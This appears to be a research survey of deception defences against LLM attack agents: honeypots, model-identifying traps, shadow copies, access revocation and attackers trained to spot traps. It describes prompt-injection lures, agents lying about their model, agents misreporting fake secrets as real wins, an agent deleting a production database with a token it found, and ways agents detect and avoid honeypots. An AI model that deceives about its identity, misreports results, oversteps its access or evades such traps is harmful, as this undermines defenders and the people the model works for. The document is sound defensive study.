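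### A honeypot on the open internet

The first attempt to count attack agents in the wild began in October 2024. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, modified the Cowrie honeypot to look like a badly protected server that accepts remote logins. They ran it on ten internet addresses in various countries, gave some of the servers names that suggested government or defence work, and made sure search engines popular with hackers listed the servers.

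To separate models from scripts, the honeypot included instructions and simple questions in its login banner, in the output of common commands and in files. Answering required understanding the text, which a script that repeats fixed commands cannot do. If the visitor complied, the honeypot then displayed prompts meant to make it describe its original instructions.

A person could also answer the questions, so the researchers measured how quickly each visitor replied. Their own test agents, running on GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas people needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary bots were just as fast as the agents, so the researchers confirmed a visitor as an agent only if it answered both correctly and quickly. A visitor that answered correctly but slowly remained a potential agent.

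| Source of the count | Contacts | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Hunting for AI Hackers*, after about three months | 7,584,034 | 7 | 1 |
| Paper, version of January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | not stated |
| Public dashboard, December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |

The first row comes from *Hunting for AI Hackers*, Reworr's account of the project. The last comes from *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a website run by Palisade Research, the organisation behind the study. The website includes confirmed agents in its count of potential ones, while Reworr's account lists its one confirmed agent separately.

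By the end of 2025, about one contact in 1.2 million had come from a potential agent. This is not the share of attackers who used one, because a single address made more than 156,000 of the contacts and the 14 potential detections came from seven addresses. With so many contacts, even a very reliable test can produce as many false detections as real ones. A test that wrongly flagged one contact in a million would have produced about 17 false detections by December 2025. In one early case, the visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person who had decided to follow the planted instructions.

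The honeypot could also miss real agents. One that recognised the planted text as a prompt injection and ignored it would look like an ordinary bot, and most recent models recognise such text. An agent that reasoned at length before each command, or that another of the defender's traps had slowed down, could exceed the 1.7 seconds and look like a person. Reworr and Volkov also watched only one kind of service, on servers that a careful attacker might have had no reason to visit. The low count is good evidence that agents were a tiny part of mass scanning in 2025, but weak evidence about targeted attacks or how common agents had become by late 2026.

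Most public data since then describe single cases. daily.dev's *Catching AI Red Teamers in the Wild* summarises a web honeypot that recorded 58 requests in 19 minutes from one address on the anonymity network Tor. The visitor changed tools and strategy during the session and took fake credentials from comments in a page's source. This behaviour is consistent with an attack agent, but a person using several tools could leave a similar record, and nobody could check which it was.

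### Making the agent say which model it uses

*Say Shibboleth* describes decoy services, called shibboleth traps, that help identify an attacking agent's model or harness from its behavior. The name comes from the Book of Judges, where the way a stranger pronounced "shibboleth" revealed where they came from. The service offers something an intruder wants, such as a set of passwords, but first requires the agent to do something that different models or harnesses do differently. The defender only records what reaches the decoy and needs no access to the agent's conversation.

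How useful a step is depends on how much the answers vary between attackers. If P(*x*) and Q(*x*) are the probabilities that two attackers give answer *x*, the total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σ |P(*x*) − Q(*x*)|

The total variation distance between two models' answers is 0 if they answer in the same way and 1 if their answers never overlap. The researchers average this distance over all pairs of attackers and try to design steps that bring the average close to 1. Suppose one model adds a job title to a form in 80% of attacks and another does so in 30%. The distance is then 0.5. If the two models are equally likely, a defender who sees one form can identify the right model at most ½(1 + 0.5) = 75% of the time.

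The most direct method is to ask the agent which model it is. In one trap, a server holding access keys for electricity substations opens a connection only after the client has named its model, as though the protocol required this. The trap obtained true names where prompt injection had failed, probably because the request looks like an ordinary condition of the service and contains no planted instruction for the agent to recognise.

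Agents asked for their name often give a false one first. Across three traps, they gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, usually that of a retired model or a placeholder. Claude Sonnet 5 gave six such names, which the server refused, before it gave its own. The researchers compiled a list of common false names in advance and accepted the first valid name not on it. This identified the model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% if they had accepted the first name given.

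### Recognising a model by its writing

A defender also needs a method that does not depend on the agent's honesty. Before the substation server hands over the keys, it requires several short documents, such as a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. It rejects very short texts and exact repeats, so the agent has to write something new each time. Models word and organise such documents differently and choose different details to include.

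To compare the texts, the researchers break each one into overlapping strings of two to five characters and give more weight to strings that are rare across all the texts. This turns a text into a long list of numbers. The average of the lists from one attack is its fingerprint, *f*. For each known model *m*, the defender stores a template T<sub>m</sub>, which is the average fingerprint from a few simulated attacks. If μ is the average of all the stored fingerprints, the chosen model is the one with the largest value of

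cos(*f* − μ, T<sub>m</sub> − μ)

The cosine is close to 1 when two fingerprints differ from the average in the same way. Adding a newly released model takes only a few simulated attacks and no retraining. More complicated methods did no better on known models and worse on new ones.

The test used 15 models, seven kinds of attack task and three general-purpose harnesses, with Claude Opus 5 running separately in Claude Code. The combined method uses the declared name if there is a valid one and the writing otherwise:

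| Trap | Declared name only | Writing only | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Server holding substation keys | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Desk that approves changes | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| Remote login to an automation server | 84% | not used | not used |

When the researchers left out one harness or one kind of task from the stored examples and tested on it, the combined accuracy stayed between 90% and 92%. Most of that accuracy came from agents giving their own names. The writing alone identified about half of the attackers, much better than the 7% expected from guessing among 15 models, but not enough to rely on for a single attack. Accuracy from the writing alone ranged from 81% for Grok 4.6 to 21% for GLM-5.3.

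A defender in a real network should expect a lower identification rate. The researchers told each agent to attack a machine that contained only the trap, so the figures do not account for agents that never find it. If half of all intruders reached a trap with 91% accuracy, the defender would identify about 45% of all intruders. The researchers also used some of the 15 models to improve the traps before the final test. An AI system designed each trap, watched simulated attacks, interviewed the attacking agents and revised the design. Models that played no part in this process might be harder to identify.

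The writing classifier also misidentifies any model that has no template, because it always chooses the nearest template. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which covers agents that browse websites, treats recognizing unknown models as a separate task. Its classifier can label an agent "unknown", and the researchers test it by leaving one agent out of the training data at a time.

### Recognising the harness

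The harness has much less influence on what an agent writes, so the defender has to look for differences in how it runs commands. The fourth trap in *Say Shibboleth* imitates a system that sends software updates to a group of machines. It records three kinds of behaviour.

Some harnesses hide passwords in a tool's output before the model reads it. The trap leaks three credentials in different formats. Two of the four harnesses tested hide different selections of these credentials, and the other two hide none. The credential the agent then tries to use, and whether it arrives whole or shortened, show what output the harness passed to the model.

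Harnesses also differ in how long they wait. The trap leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds. One harness may end the command after a fixed time, while another leaves it running and lets the model work on something else. Finally, the task requires checks on several machines, and the trap records whether the requests arrive together or one after another.

The researchers wrote their rules before running the test, using the default settings in the source code of about 20 harnesses. The rules correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs, ranging from 87% to 96% by harness. In 44% of runs, the identification relied on a clear-cut observation and was always correct. Most of the other identifications relied on behaviour that the model could also have caused, for example by choosing to run its commands one at a time. Claude Opus 5 was the only model tested in Claude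 Code, so the result for that harness could partly reflect the model.

Other researchers have looked for similar traces in web agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) runs three open-source agents on the same model, so that any differences come from the agents' software. It records how each one sets up an encrypted connection, what its web requests contain and how it behaves in the browser. *FP-Agent* finds that typing and scrolling patterns tell browsing agents from people and from each other much better than the browser's technical details do. An agent that sends requests from a command line does not type or scroll in a page, so this method would miss many attack agents.

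*AgentTrace* (2026) tries to identify a model from its use of tools, and tests whether this can separate models that share a tokeniser, such as the small and large versions of Llama 3. According to *Say Shibboleth*, it asks the agent to copy ambiguous strings into a tool and observes how the agent repairs the resulting errors. This suits a customer who suspects that a company has substituted a cheaper model, because the customer can give the agent instructions, but a defender can't count on an intruder to follow them. A system called Trace was tested in conditions closer to a defender's. It identified the right model family in 98% of sessions from the commands an agent ran on a honeypot, but it had to distinguish only seven models, one from each family, in a single scenario.

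### When the agent hides its name

An operator who expects the question can tell the agent to lie. *Say Shibboleth* tested this with six models on the change-approval trap, using one kind of attack task. The agents had instructions never to reveal their identity and to give the name of a particular other model. They gave the false name in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method's accuracy fell just as far, because it accepted any valid name.

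Analysing the agents' writing identified 77% of those that lied about their name, compared with 81% without the instruction to lie. Both figures are well above the 54% for all 15 models on the same trap, so this smaller set of models was probably easier to identify. The instruction also covered only the name, and the agents made no special effort to disguise their writing style.

The researchers then changed the rule to accept a name only if it belonged to a model they had a template for. This raised the combined accuracy against lying agents from 8% to 79% and did not affect the results for honest ones. But all three false names in the test belonged to models without templates. If an attacker had given the name of a model with a template, the new rule would have accepted the lie. A safer rule would also compare the name with the writing and report uncertainty when they disagreed, although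 it would then reject some honest answers.

A small public deployment of the trap has recorded real attacks. In one, the trap identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, although the researchers had studied neither the model nor the harness. When an agent honestly declares its model, the defender can identify it without having any examples of that model, which the writing classifier can't do. The researchers describe such findings as sparse so far and have not reported how many attacks the deployment received.

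### What a defender gains from knowing the model

Knowing which model is attacking can help a defender choose a trap. Tracebit's refusal text, for example, used one subject for Western models and another for Chinese ones. Identifying the model may help little here, because a defender can plant both texts in advance at almost no cost. It helps more when a defence is expensive, or when the defence could disrupt the company's own agents and the defender wants to use it only against a different model.

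The harness can matter just as much. Flooding an agent with text achieves little if its harness cuts long output, and an unanswered request causes little delay if the harness lets the model continue other work.

Such choices are useful during an attack only if the defender can identify the model quickly. In one recorded run on an earlier version of the substation trap, Kimi K3 gave its name the first time it tried to open a connection, and it had written all five required texts 62 seconds after its first request. That would leave time to respond to many attacks, but *Say Shibboleth* analyses its records afterwards and does not test a response. A defender who only wants to revoke the intruder's access doesn't need to know which model it is.

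Defenders could use the records from many attacks to learn which models and harnesses intruders use, and so which to include in their tests. Much of this information now comes from attackers' mistakes. In July 2026, Unit 42, a threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, identified DeepSeek and a harness called Hermes Agent in one campaign because the attacker had left session logs and configuration files exposed.

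Knowing which model an attacker uses is much less helpful for identifying who is behind the attack. Anyone can rent or download a popular model, and two unrelated groups may use the same one with the same free harness. If the attacker rents the model, the provider might be able to match the time and text of the requests to an account. This won't work if the attacker runs the model on their own hardware, because no provider handles the requests.

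## Moving a confirmed attacker to a copy, compared with ordinary hardening

After a decoy reveals an intruder, AgentSnare, the adaptive decoy by Wang and colleagues, and AgentTrap both keep feeding the agent false material while the real application stays within its reach. Roh and colleagues instead send every later request from a confirmed attacker to a shadow copy, an isolated clone of the application, so an agent that exploits a real flaw breaks into the clone.

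A defender can also remove the weakness. In experiments also from November 2026, Ghifiardi found that decoys prevented no break-ins beyond those that this ordinary hardening had already prevented. This is consistent with Roh and colleagues' result, because only Ghifiardi's defender knew what the weakness was.

### Earlier ways of moving an attacker

The idea of moving an intruder to a copy predates language-model agents. *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots* (Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues, 2005) describes a system in which detectors check all the traffic to a server and pass unusual requests to a "shadow", a second instance of the same software with extra checks for attacks. The shadow shares its internal state with the normal instance. It undoes any changes made by a request that proves to be an attack, and answers harmless requests correctly but more slowly.

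This meant false alarms did little harm, so an operator could set the detectors to be very sensitive. But the shadow could undo only attacks it recognised, and the prototype recognised only memory violations, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for it.

Honey-patches followed in 2014. An ordinary patch makes an exploit fail, so the attacker knows to try something else. A honey-patch fixes the flaw in the real server but moves anyone who tries to exploit it to an unpatched decoy, where the exploit works. The defender has to know about the flaw before writing such a patch.

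Roh and colleagues credit both designs. Their own version doesn't require the defender to know the flaw or recognise a successful exploit, because nothing that happens on an isolated copy affects the real application. However, the copy can't properly serve a harmless user who ends up there by mistake.

### How the planning and routing work

Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an analyst and a designer, prepare the deception before any attack. The analyst reads the application's code and configuration and sends test requests to a staging copy. It writes a profile of the application and a ranked list of at most ten places where an attack seems likely. It has no web access and receives no CVE or description of a flaw. The designer sees only the profile and the list. It plans decoy pages, fake endpoints (web addresses that accept requests from programs), hints that lead attackers to both,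 honeytokens and detection rules.

Automatic checks reject plans that would interfere with the real application. For example, a decoy page can only use an address that the real application doesn't use. Planning had a median cost of $2.02 to $2.40 per application, depending on the experiment, and took roughly 7 to 16 minutes.

During an attack, a router passes on each request. In the basic version of the defence, the router follows the finished plan and uses no language model. It keeps every client in one of three states:

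| State | What puts a client in this state | Where the client's requests go |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Every client starts here | Real application |
| Suspect | A request that resembles an exploit, or a burst of requests for missing pages | Real application |
| Confirmed | Using a honeytoken, opening a decoy or fake endpoint, or sending an apparent exploit to a place on the analyst's list | Shadow copy |

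A client's status can move from normal towards confirmed attacker but never back. The request that confirms the client as an attacker itself goes to the shadow copy, which has its own network, storage and false secret. In practice, a company would also have to fill the copy with invented records, since an attacker who breaks into it can take whatever is there.

### Three experiments

Roh and colleagues gave each attacker a list of eight kinds of damage, any of which would count as a break-in, and the address of a web application with a serious flaw. They told the attacker nothing about the flaw. Each attacker had one counted run per application in each condition, and a benchmark program checked whether it had succeeded.

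The first experiment used Claude Opus 4.8 to attack the 40 applications in CVE-Bench. The researchers had developed the defence using the same attacker and applications, so the result may overstate how well the defence works. In the second experiment, they switched the attacker to ARTEX, the framework found in real intrusions since August, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the third, ARTEX attacked 20 newly built targets that the researchers had not used to design the defence.

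| Attacker and targets | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, with the shadow copy | Exploit worked only on the copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new targets | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

In the second experiment, 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid. One application never started, the set-up failed for another, and in seven runs ARTEX used a prohibited web tool. ARTEX didn't compromise the real application in any of those seven runs either.

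The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the second experiment, 30 targets had valid runs both with and without the defence. ARTEX compromised 15 of them without the defence and none with it. If the defence had no effect, the probability of a split this one-sided would be about 0.00006.

The remaining risk is less certain. Across both ARTEX experiments, the defence had valid runs on 30 targets that ARTEX could compromise without it. The defence failed on none of them, but the 95% confidence interval for the risk of failure still extends to 11.6%.

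On 22 of those 30 targets, ARTEX's exploit worked on the copy, so the defence mostly redirected successful attacks rather than making them fail. On the other eight, the lures or the router's deliberate delays may have hindered ARTEX, or it may have done worse by chance.

Roh and colleagues also tried a version with stricter routing rules and a language model that added new decoys to the copy during the attack. Claude's successes fell from five to one with this version, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

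### False secrets in the attacker's report

An agent that attacks a copy can also mislead its own operator. After each run, Roh and colleagues' software took the first value in ARTEX's results that looked like a secret. In 55 of the 110 valid runs with either version of the defence, that value was a planted fake. ARTEX reported the fake as genuine in 30 of those runs and questioned it in 7. In the other 18, the fake appeared only in a tool's raw output.

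In 20 of those 30 runs, ARTEX had no working exploit, so its operator would have received a false report of success based entirely on a lure. Ten reports called some item a decoy or a trap, but five of those ten still presented a planted secret as genuine. The questionnaire by Prinos and colleagues showed a similar gap between recognising traps and avoiding them, although here the agent usually recognised one trap and believed a different one.

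The counts are approximate. The software captured only one value per run, so it could have missed other false findings. The researchers sorted the reports only once, with a language model's help and no independent check.

ARTEX also obtained the copy's false secret in 50 of the 117 recorded runs, and never the real one. A false secret can waste the time of an operator who tries to use or sell it. If it is also a honeytoken, using it raises another alarm, possibly long after the attack and from a different address.

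### The exposed period before confirmation

The real application receives all of a client's requests until the router confirms that the client is an attacker. An attacker that exploits the flaw before then succeeds, however convincing the copy is. Claude obtained the real secret this way in one of its five successes.

The router usually confirmed ARTEX as an attacker quickly, after a median of 6 requests and 27 seconds on CVE-Bench and 5 requests and 20 seconds on the new targets. Apparent exploits reached the real application before confirmation in only 2 of the 51 valid runs with the basic defence, and none of them worked.

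The defense's success in one run looks more like luck. ARTEX opened a decoy 133 seconds into the attack, but by then it had sent more than 31,000 requests to an upload address that did not exist on the application. The analyst had missed the application's vulnerable part, so ARTEX might have succeeded with a better guess.

Such misses were common. The analyst's list named the vulnerable part in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans, even though the flaws dated from 2023 and 2024 and the model may have read about them in training. The analyst missed the vulnerable part in 6 of the 15 CVE-Bench targets that ARTEX had compromised without the defence. ARTEX still failed to compromise the real application in those 6 cases because it first opened a lure or attacked a different place on the list.

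The defence therefore depends partly on the attacker exploring. An attacker who already knows the flaw does not need to, and the researchers' exploits for the easiest new targets took only two or three requests. The fully automated system that Google described in November works out flaws from software updates, so it would start with an exploit ready. If the flaw was not on the analyst's list, the router would at most mark the attacker as a suspect and still pass the exploit to the real application.

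### Moving compared with blocking

Roh and colleagues compared the shadow copy with no defence, but not with refusing a confirmed attacker's requests. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs with the basic defence, the router confirmed ARTEX as an attacker because it had aimed an apparent exploit at a place on the analyst's list. A web application firewall, which filters out requests that resemble attacks, might have stopped some of these requests without any lures. In the other 23 runs, the router confirmed ARTEX because ARTEX had opened a decoy or a fake endpoint.

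In these tests, refusing all requests after confirmation should have protected the real application as well as the copy did. Neither method changes what happens before confirmation, and both keep the attacker away from the real application afterwards. Each attacker also had its own connection point, so it could not escape a block by changing its address.

Any advantage of the copy must therefore come from how the attacker behaves after confirmation. A blocked agent gets errors and may come back from another address, where the router would treat it as a new client. An agent on the copy gets roughly the expected responses and has less reason to leave. In the third experiment, ARTEX kept sending requests for a median of 1,490 seconds after confirmation, about the length of its 25-minute budget. That is a substantial delay, but ARTEX had no other target to attack. The copy also requires more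 resources than a block, because each protected application needs a second running instance.

The copy adds a risk because it contains the same flaw as the real application and the defender lets attackers exploit it. If the copy is not properly isolated, the attacker may gain a foothold in the defender's network. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* describes a pilot by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers of deception tools. The centre warned that badly configured tools could miss threats, create a false sense of security or help attackers enter a network.

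### What decoys add to hardening

In Ghifiardi's first study, the small agent that ignored every decoy had found the web service's real key on a debugging page. That key let it export the protected records, so it had no reason to look further.

This happened once with fixed decoys and once with adaptive ones. The two runs used the same random seed, the same number of requests and 8,030 tokens each, so they are probably not much more informative than a single run. In a third run, with no decoys, the agent found the key but tried the wrong export addresses until it ran out of time. The agent did better with decoys than without them in these runs, but one run per condition can't establish much.

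Ghifiardi then put the bait where the leak had been and ran a controlled test with a smaller model of four billion parameters. Each condition had 20 sessions:

| Condition | What the debugging page returned | Records exported | Attacker's access revoked |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening | An error, because the page was gone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardening and deception | A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

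Only one session in the last condition had no revocation. In that session, the agent tried a key that the service did not recognise and then ran out of turns.

Ghifiardi concludes that prevention comes from closing the real weakness and that deception adds detection. This is right for the situation tested, but the result could hardly have been different, because hardening had removed the only weakness and left no export for the decoy to prevent. The comparison would be more informative if the service had a second flaw the defender had overlooked, because revoking the agent's access might then stop it before it found that flaw.

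The test also covered only one invented service and one small model, and the model's instructions included the addresses for finding the key and exporting the records. Even for this model, 20 sessions without an export are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. A stronger agent might distrust a key found on a debugging page, or look for another way in after losing access.

The result still matters for how a defender spends time and money. A company that knows about a leaked key should remove it before planting decoys. In a decoy study with no hardened condition, the decoys can appear to provide a benefit that a simple repair would have provided.

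### Cutting off access

Revocation is a lighter response than a shadow copy. The service rejects a client's requests for a limited period, 15 minutes in Ghifiardi's design, even if the client has a valid key.

Ghifiardi tested this on Google Cloud with OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot. The attacking client received a valid key in advance, so only the alarm could stop it. Its attempt to log in to the honeypot triggered an alert, which led the service to revoke its access 13 milliseconds later. The service refused the attacking client's next export at most 303 milliseconds after the login attempt began. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. These timings come from a single run on a small system.

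If a service responds to alerts automatically, an attacker could forge one to lock out a real customer. Ghifiardi's service accepted alerts only from the honeypot's known address and rejected forged, repeated or old messages. But it identified clients by network address, so revoking an address shared by a whole office could lock out everyone there.

Most of the delay before revocation may come from the attacker rather than the defender. In a later trial with several agents working together, the service revoked three agents' access the first time they used the fake key, but that was 39 to 59 seconds after it had served them the bait. An agent can do a lot in that time if it can reach another weakness. After the revocation, the service refused 58 further requests from the three agents, and the rest of the group kept its access.

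### Harm to legitimate users and agents

AI agents weaken the assumption that only attackers touch decoys. In one of the group trials, the legitimate agent used Ghifiardi's fake key and lost its access. In another, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. These two small trials show that a legitimate agent can take the bait, but not how often that happens.

Real agents also use keys they come across. The security company GitGuardian describes a case from April 2026 in which the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working for a software company. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and its backups. If that token had been a honeytoken, the alarm would have been false in the sense that there was no intruder, but very useful because the agent would have triggered it instead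 of deleting the database.

Agents' routine work often involves stored passwords. *When AI agents look like attackers* (Sophos, 2026) reports that attempts to reach stored credentials made up 56.2% of the coding-agent activity that Sophos' software blocked over a week, measured by the number of machines affected. Fake credentials are among the most common honeytokens, so if a company has many coding agents, some of them will probably find the fake credentials.

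The effect of a false alarm depends on the response. If the service revokes a client's access, the client gets an error, and a person can complain or wait 15 minutes. A customer moved to the shadow copy might place an order, see a normal confirmation page and never receive anything, because the order exists only on the copy. Roh and colleagues' router never moves anyone back, so they advise operators to keep a way to release clients. Anagnostakis and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the shadow share its state with the real server, but an exploit that the shadow failed to detect could then do real damage.

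Roh and colleagues tested whether the router would mistake a harmless visitor for an attacker by using a crawler, a program that follows links through a website. Across 117 runs, the router never confirmed the crawler as an attacker and marked it as suspect twice, both times on an application with broken links. That is encouraging, but the crawler did not log in, search, upload files or send requests as another company's software might. Even if the router wrongly confirmed only one visitor in a thousand, a site with 50,000 visitors a day would send 50 people a day to the copy.

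A defender can send fewer legitimate users to the copy by requiring more evidence before treating a client as an attacker, but real attackers then spend longer in the real application. The right amount of evidence probably depends on the service. An internal administration page with ten known users can require much less than a public shop.

### Detection, or time before a patch exists

Ghifiardi's case for deception as detection is strongest when the defender already knows how to remove the weakness, but defenders often don't. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports an estimate by the security company Mandiant that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a vulnerability, on average, seven days before its patch came out. In 2018 they began 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These averages can mislead, because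 a few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months would pull the mean down, but the trend is clear.

Organisations also take time to install available patches. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*, which draws on Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days the previous year.

Roh and colleagues' experiments fit this situation much better than Ghifiardi's, because the flaw stayed open on the real application throughout and the defender had not been told about it. The defender protected all 30 targets that ARTEX could otherwise compromise, which is good evidence that a defender can gain time without a patch. It is still unknown whether the lures and the copy gained more time than blocking would have.

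How long the defence would protect an unpatched application is also uncertain, because each run lasted about 25 minutes and involved one attacker, whereas such an application may face many attackers over several weeks. Claude compromised 5 of the 40 defended applications, or 12.5%. If ten such agents attacked an application one after another and their chances of success were independent, at least one would succeed about 74% of the time. If every agent compromised the same five applications and no others, the figure would stay at 12.5%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because every attacker faces the same gaps in the analyst's list, but luck also affects which page an agent tries first. With one run per application, the experiments can't show which figure is closer.

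An owner who learns of a flaw before a patch exists could add the vulnerable part of the application to the router's list by hand. The router would then confirm as an attacker anyone whose request to that part looked like an exploit, much as a honey-patch would. Blocking the same requests with a firewall rule would be simpler, but the attacker would see that the attempt had failed.

Detection can itself shorten the dangerous period if the attacker is on a copy. ARTEX's exploit worked on the copy in 26 of the 51 valid runs with the basic defence. An owner who recorded the traffic there could see which request had worked and learn of a flaw the analyst might have missed. The owner could then disable the vulnerable feature or start on a patch while the real application was still intact.

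## Attackers that expect deception

Most of the attackers in these tests were not warned that they might meet deception, but an operator who reads the same papers as the defender can easily warn an agent. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that a warning would help less than it seems to, because the agent must still act on imperfect information and any data point in a defended network could be a trap. They argue that an agent that distrusted everything would be unable to act, but that trusting what it finds would leave it open to exploitation.

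Trust leads to an attacker's capture only where the defender has put something false on its route. Ghifiardi's unsuspecting agents reached the real records when nothing on their route was false, and fell for the bait when it lay on the route. In a later trial, some even tried the same fake key again minutes after they had lost access by using it.

The claim that distrust leads to paralysis needs tests with attackers that know about the defence.

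### Eight ways to prepare an agent

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues prepared PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, in eight ways. They used 2,000 data points, half of them containing payloads, as training data or as a store of examples. They made the test set by having GPT-4o reword the same data points.

| Preparation | Harmless items rejected | Payloads rejected | Defence success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
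| None | – | – | 83.9% |
| Warning with excerpts from their paper | 8.8% | 6.5% | 78.1% |
| Warning with similar payloads as examples | 8.1% | 10.6% | 74.0% |
| Simple word-based filter | 5.8% | 16.7% | 70.4% |
| Filter built on a small language model | 66.1% | 94.6% | 5.0% |
| Further training of GPT-4o | 49.2% | 81.8% | 10.7% |
| Standing instruction to avoid the defences | 94.1% | 98.7% | 1.0% |
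| Protective text optimised against manipulation | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Majority vote of the detectors | 25.1% | 82.5% | 14.2% |

The excerpts did not enable GPT-4o to tell payloads from ordinary text, since it rejected a slightly larger share of the harmless items than of the payloads. The strict instructions worked by making it reject nearly everything.

The majority vote was the best compromise, but Ayzenshteyn and colleagues still consider it inadequate because an agent that reads ten traps would have a 78% chance of falling for at least one, if the outcomes are independent. The preparation did help, since under the same assumption the agent would have to read about 12 traps to be as likely to fall for at least one as the unprepared agent was to fall for a single trap (84%).

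Rejecting a quarter of the harmless material hinders an attacker less when there are more routes into the network. If an attack needs five particular facts and the agent has a 75% chance of keeping each, it keeps all five only 24% of the time. If any one of the five would be enough, it almost always keeps at least one. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested the prepared agents on single items, not in full attacks, so their results don't show how many break-ins the false alarms would have prevented.

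The test set also differs from a real network, where payloads would make up far less than half of what an agent reads. If 10 items in 1,000 were payloads, the majority vote would reject about 8 of them along with 248 harmless items, so only 3% of its rejections would be correct. An attacker who expected traps to be rare would probably choose a less strict filter, which would let more payloads through. But the attacker's filters also had an unrealistic advantage in the test, because every test item was a reworded version of one in the training material.

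The dilemma was also milder for other models. Under the standing instruction, GPT-4o rejected 94% of the harmless items, but Llama 3.1 rejected only 29%, and the defence succeeded against it 21% of the time. With the excerpts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected under 8% of the harmless items, and 49% of the payloads worked on it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues do not report rates for these models on this test without the warning, so it is unclear how much the warning helped, but an attacker could evidently have chosen a better model than GPT-4o for this purpose.

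Off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors did no better. Meta's Prompt-Guard flagged 29% of the prompts that contained no injection. When the researchers used a language model to check for injections, it often began a penetration test instead.

These models all date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how a warning would affect agents in late 2026.

### Agents that know the signs of a honeypot

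In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) tested the effect of telling an agent what to suspect, as well as giving it a general warning to be suspicious. They built an attack agent, Rouxii, and ran it with three open models against common open-source honeypots. One version's instructions explained the known signs of these honeypots. The other version used the same tools and collected nearly the same evidence, but without the explanation.

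The agents without the explanation correctly identified 19% of the honeypots, and those with it identified 97%. False alarms also fell, from 7 to 1 in 142 classifications of a genuine service. This contradicts the claim that an agent can avoid traps only by rejecting useful material too. The agents without the explanation already had the evidence but failed to interpret it.

But the test favoured the attacker. Researchers had already published the signs of these honeypots, and the test included only one kind of genuine service. The 97% result therefore shows that a widely used honeypot in its standard form may not fool a well-informed agent, but it is weak evidence about a decoy built for one company. Many operators make their honeypots easier to recognise by not updating them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide survey of 7,605 honeypots in which 27% had not been updated in the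 previous 31 months. They also found flaws in the honeypot software and reported them to its maintainers, which gives operators another reason to install updates.

Recognising honeypots is useful to an attacker mainly because it saves effort for other targets. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent separate detection tools and a fixed budget for a laboratory network of 12 genuine machines and 8 honeypots. With $5, it confirmed access to an average of 3.66 genuine machines, compared with 3.00 for an agent that divided its budget equally among the machines and 2.33 for one that chose at random. With $1, all three did equally badly.

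These averages come from three runs each, so the totals at $5 were 11, 9 and 7 machines, and the gap between the best two could easily be chance. The drop in wasted money is more striking. Half of the honeypots passed the agent's first check, but a second check after entry cut the average amount spent in a honeypot from 50 cents to about 4 cents. The second check made no mistakes, partly because the researchers had configured the honeypots and genuine machines differently in a way it could measure.

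An agent that recognises a honeypot can save money and still be detected. Both kinds of agent had to contact a honeypot to judge it, and the second check came after the agent had already broken in. On an internal network where nobody has a reason to touch the decoy, the alarm would have gone off by then. An attacker that recognises honeypots therefore removes most of the delay but much less of the warning. Defenders lose more of the warning on the open internet, where they learn almost nothing from a single probe.

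### Decoys whose signs are not known

Wang and colleagues tested whether Rouxii could also see through AgentSnare, their adaptive decoy. Running on GPT-5.4, Rouxii exploited three real applications with no defence, one when the decoy was HoneyLLMd and none when it was AgentSnare. A drop from three to zero could be luck. The agent's behaviour is better evidence, because it spent as much of its effort in the decoy as the unsuspecting GPT-5.4 attacker had:

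| GPT-5.4 against AgentSnare | Unsuspecting agent | Rouxii |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all tool calls made to the decoy | 37.7% | 39.6% |
| Share of calls made to the decoy after entering it | 45.0% | 50.2% |
| Claims of success based on the decoy | 166 of 172 (96.5%) | 236 of 304 (77.6%) |

Wang and colleagues interpret the last row as a sign that Rouxii was more cautious about what it submitted. But Rouxii also made many more claims, and the number based on false evidence rose from 166 to 236. The two agents ran in different harnesses, so expecting deception may not have caused either change. Rouxii's knowledge also concerns other honeypots. A harder test would use an attacker that had studied AgentSnare itself.

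The shadow-copy experiments by Roh and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their Claude attacker could identify typical kinds of bait and submitted none of the fake secrets, but this did not help once the router had moved the agent to the copy.

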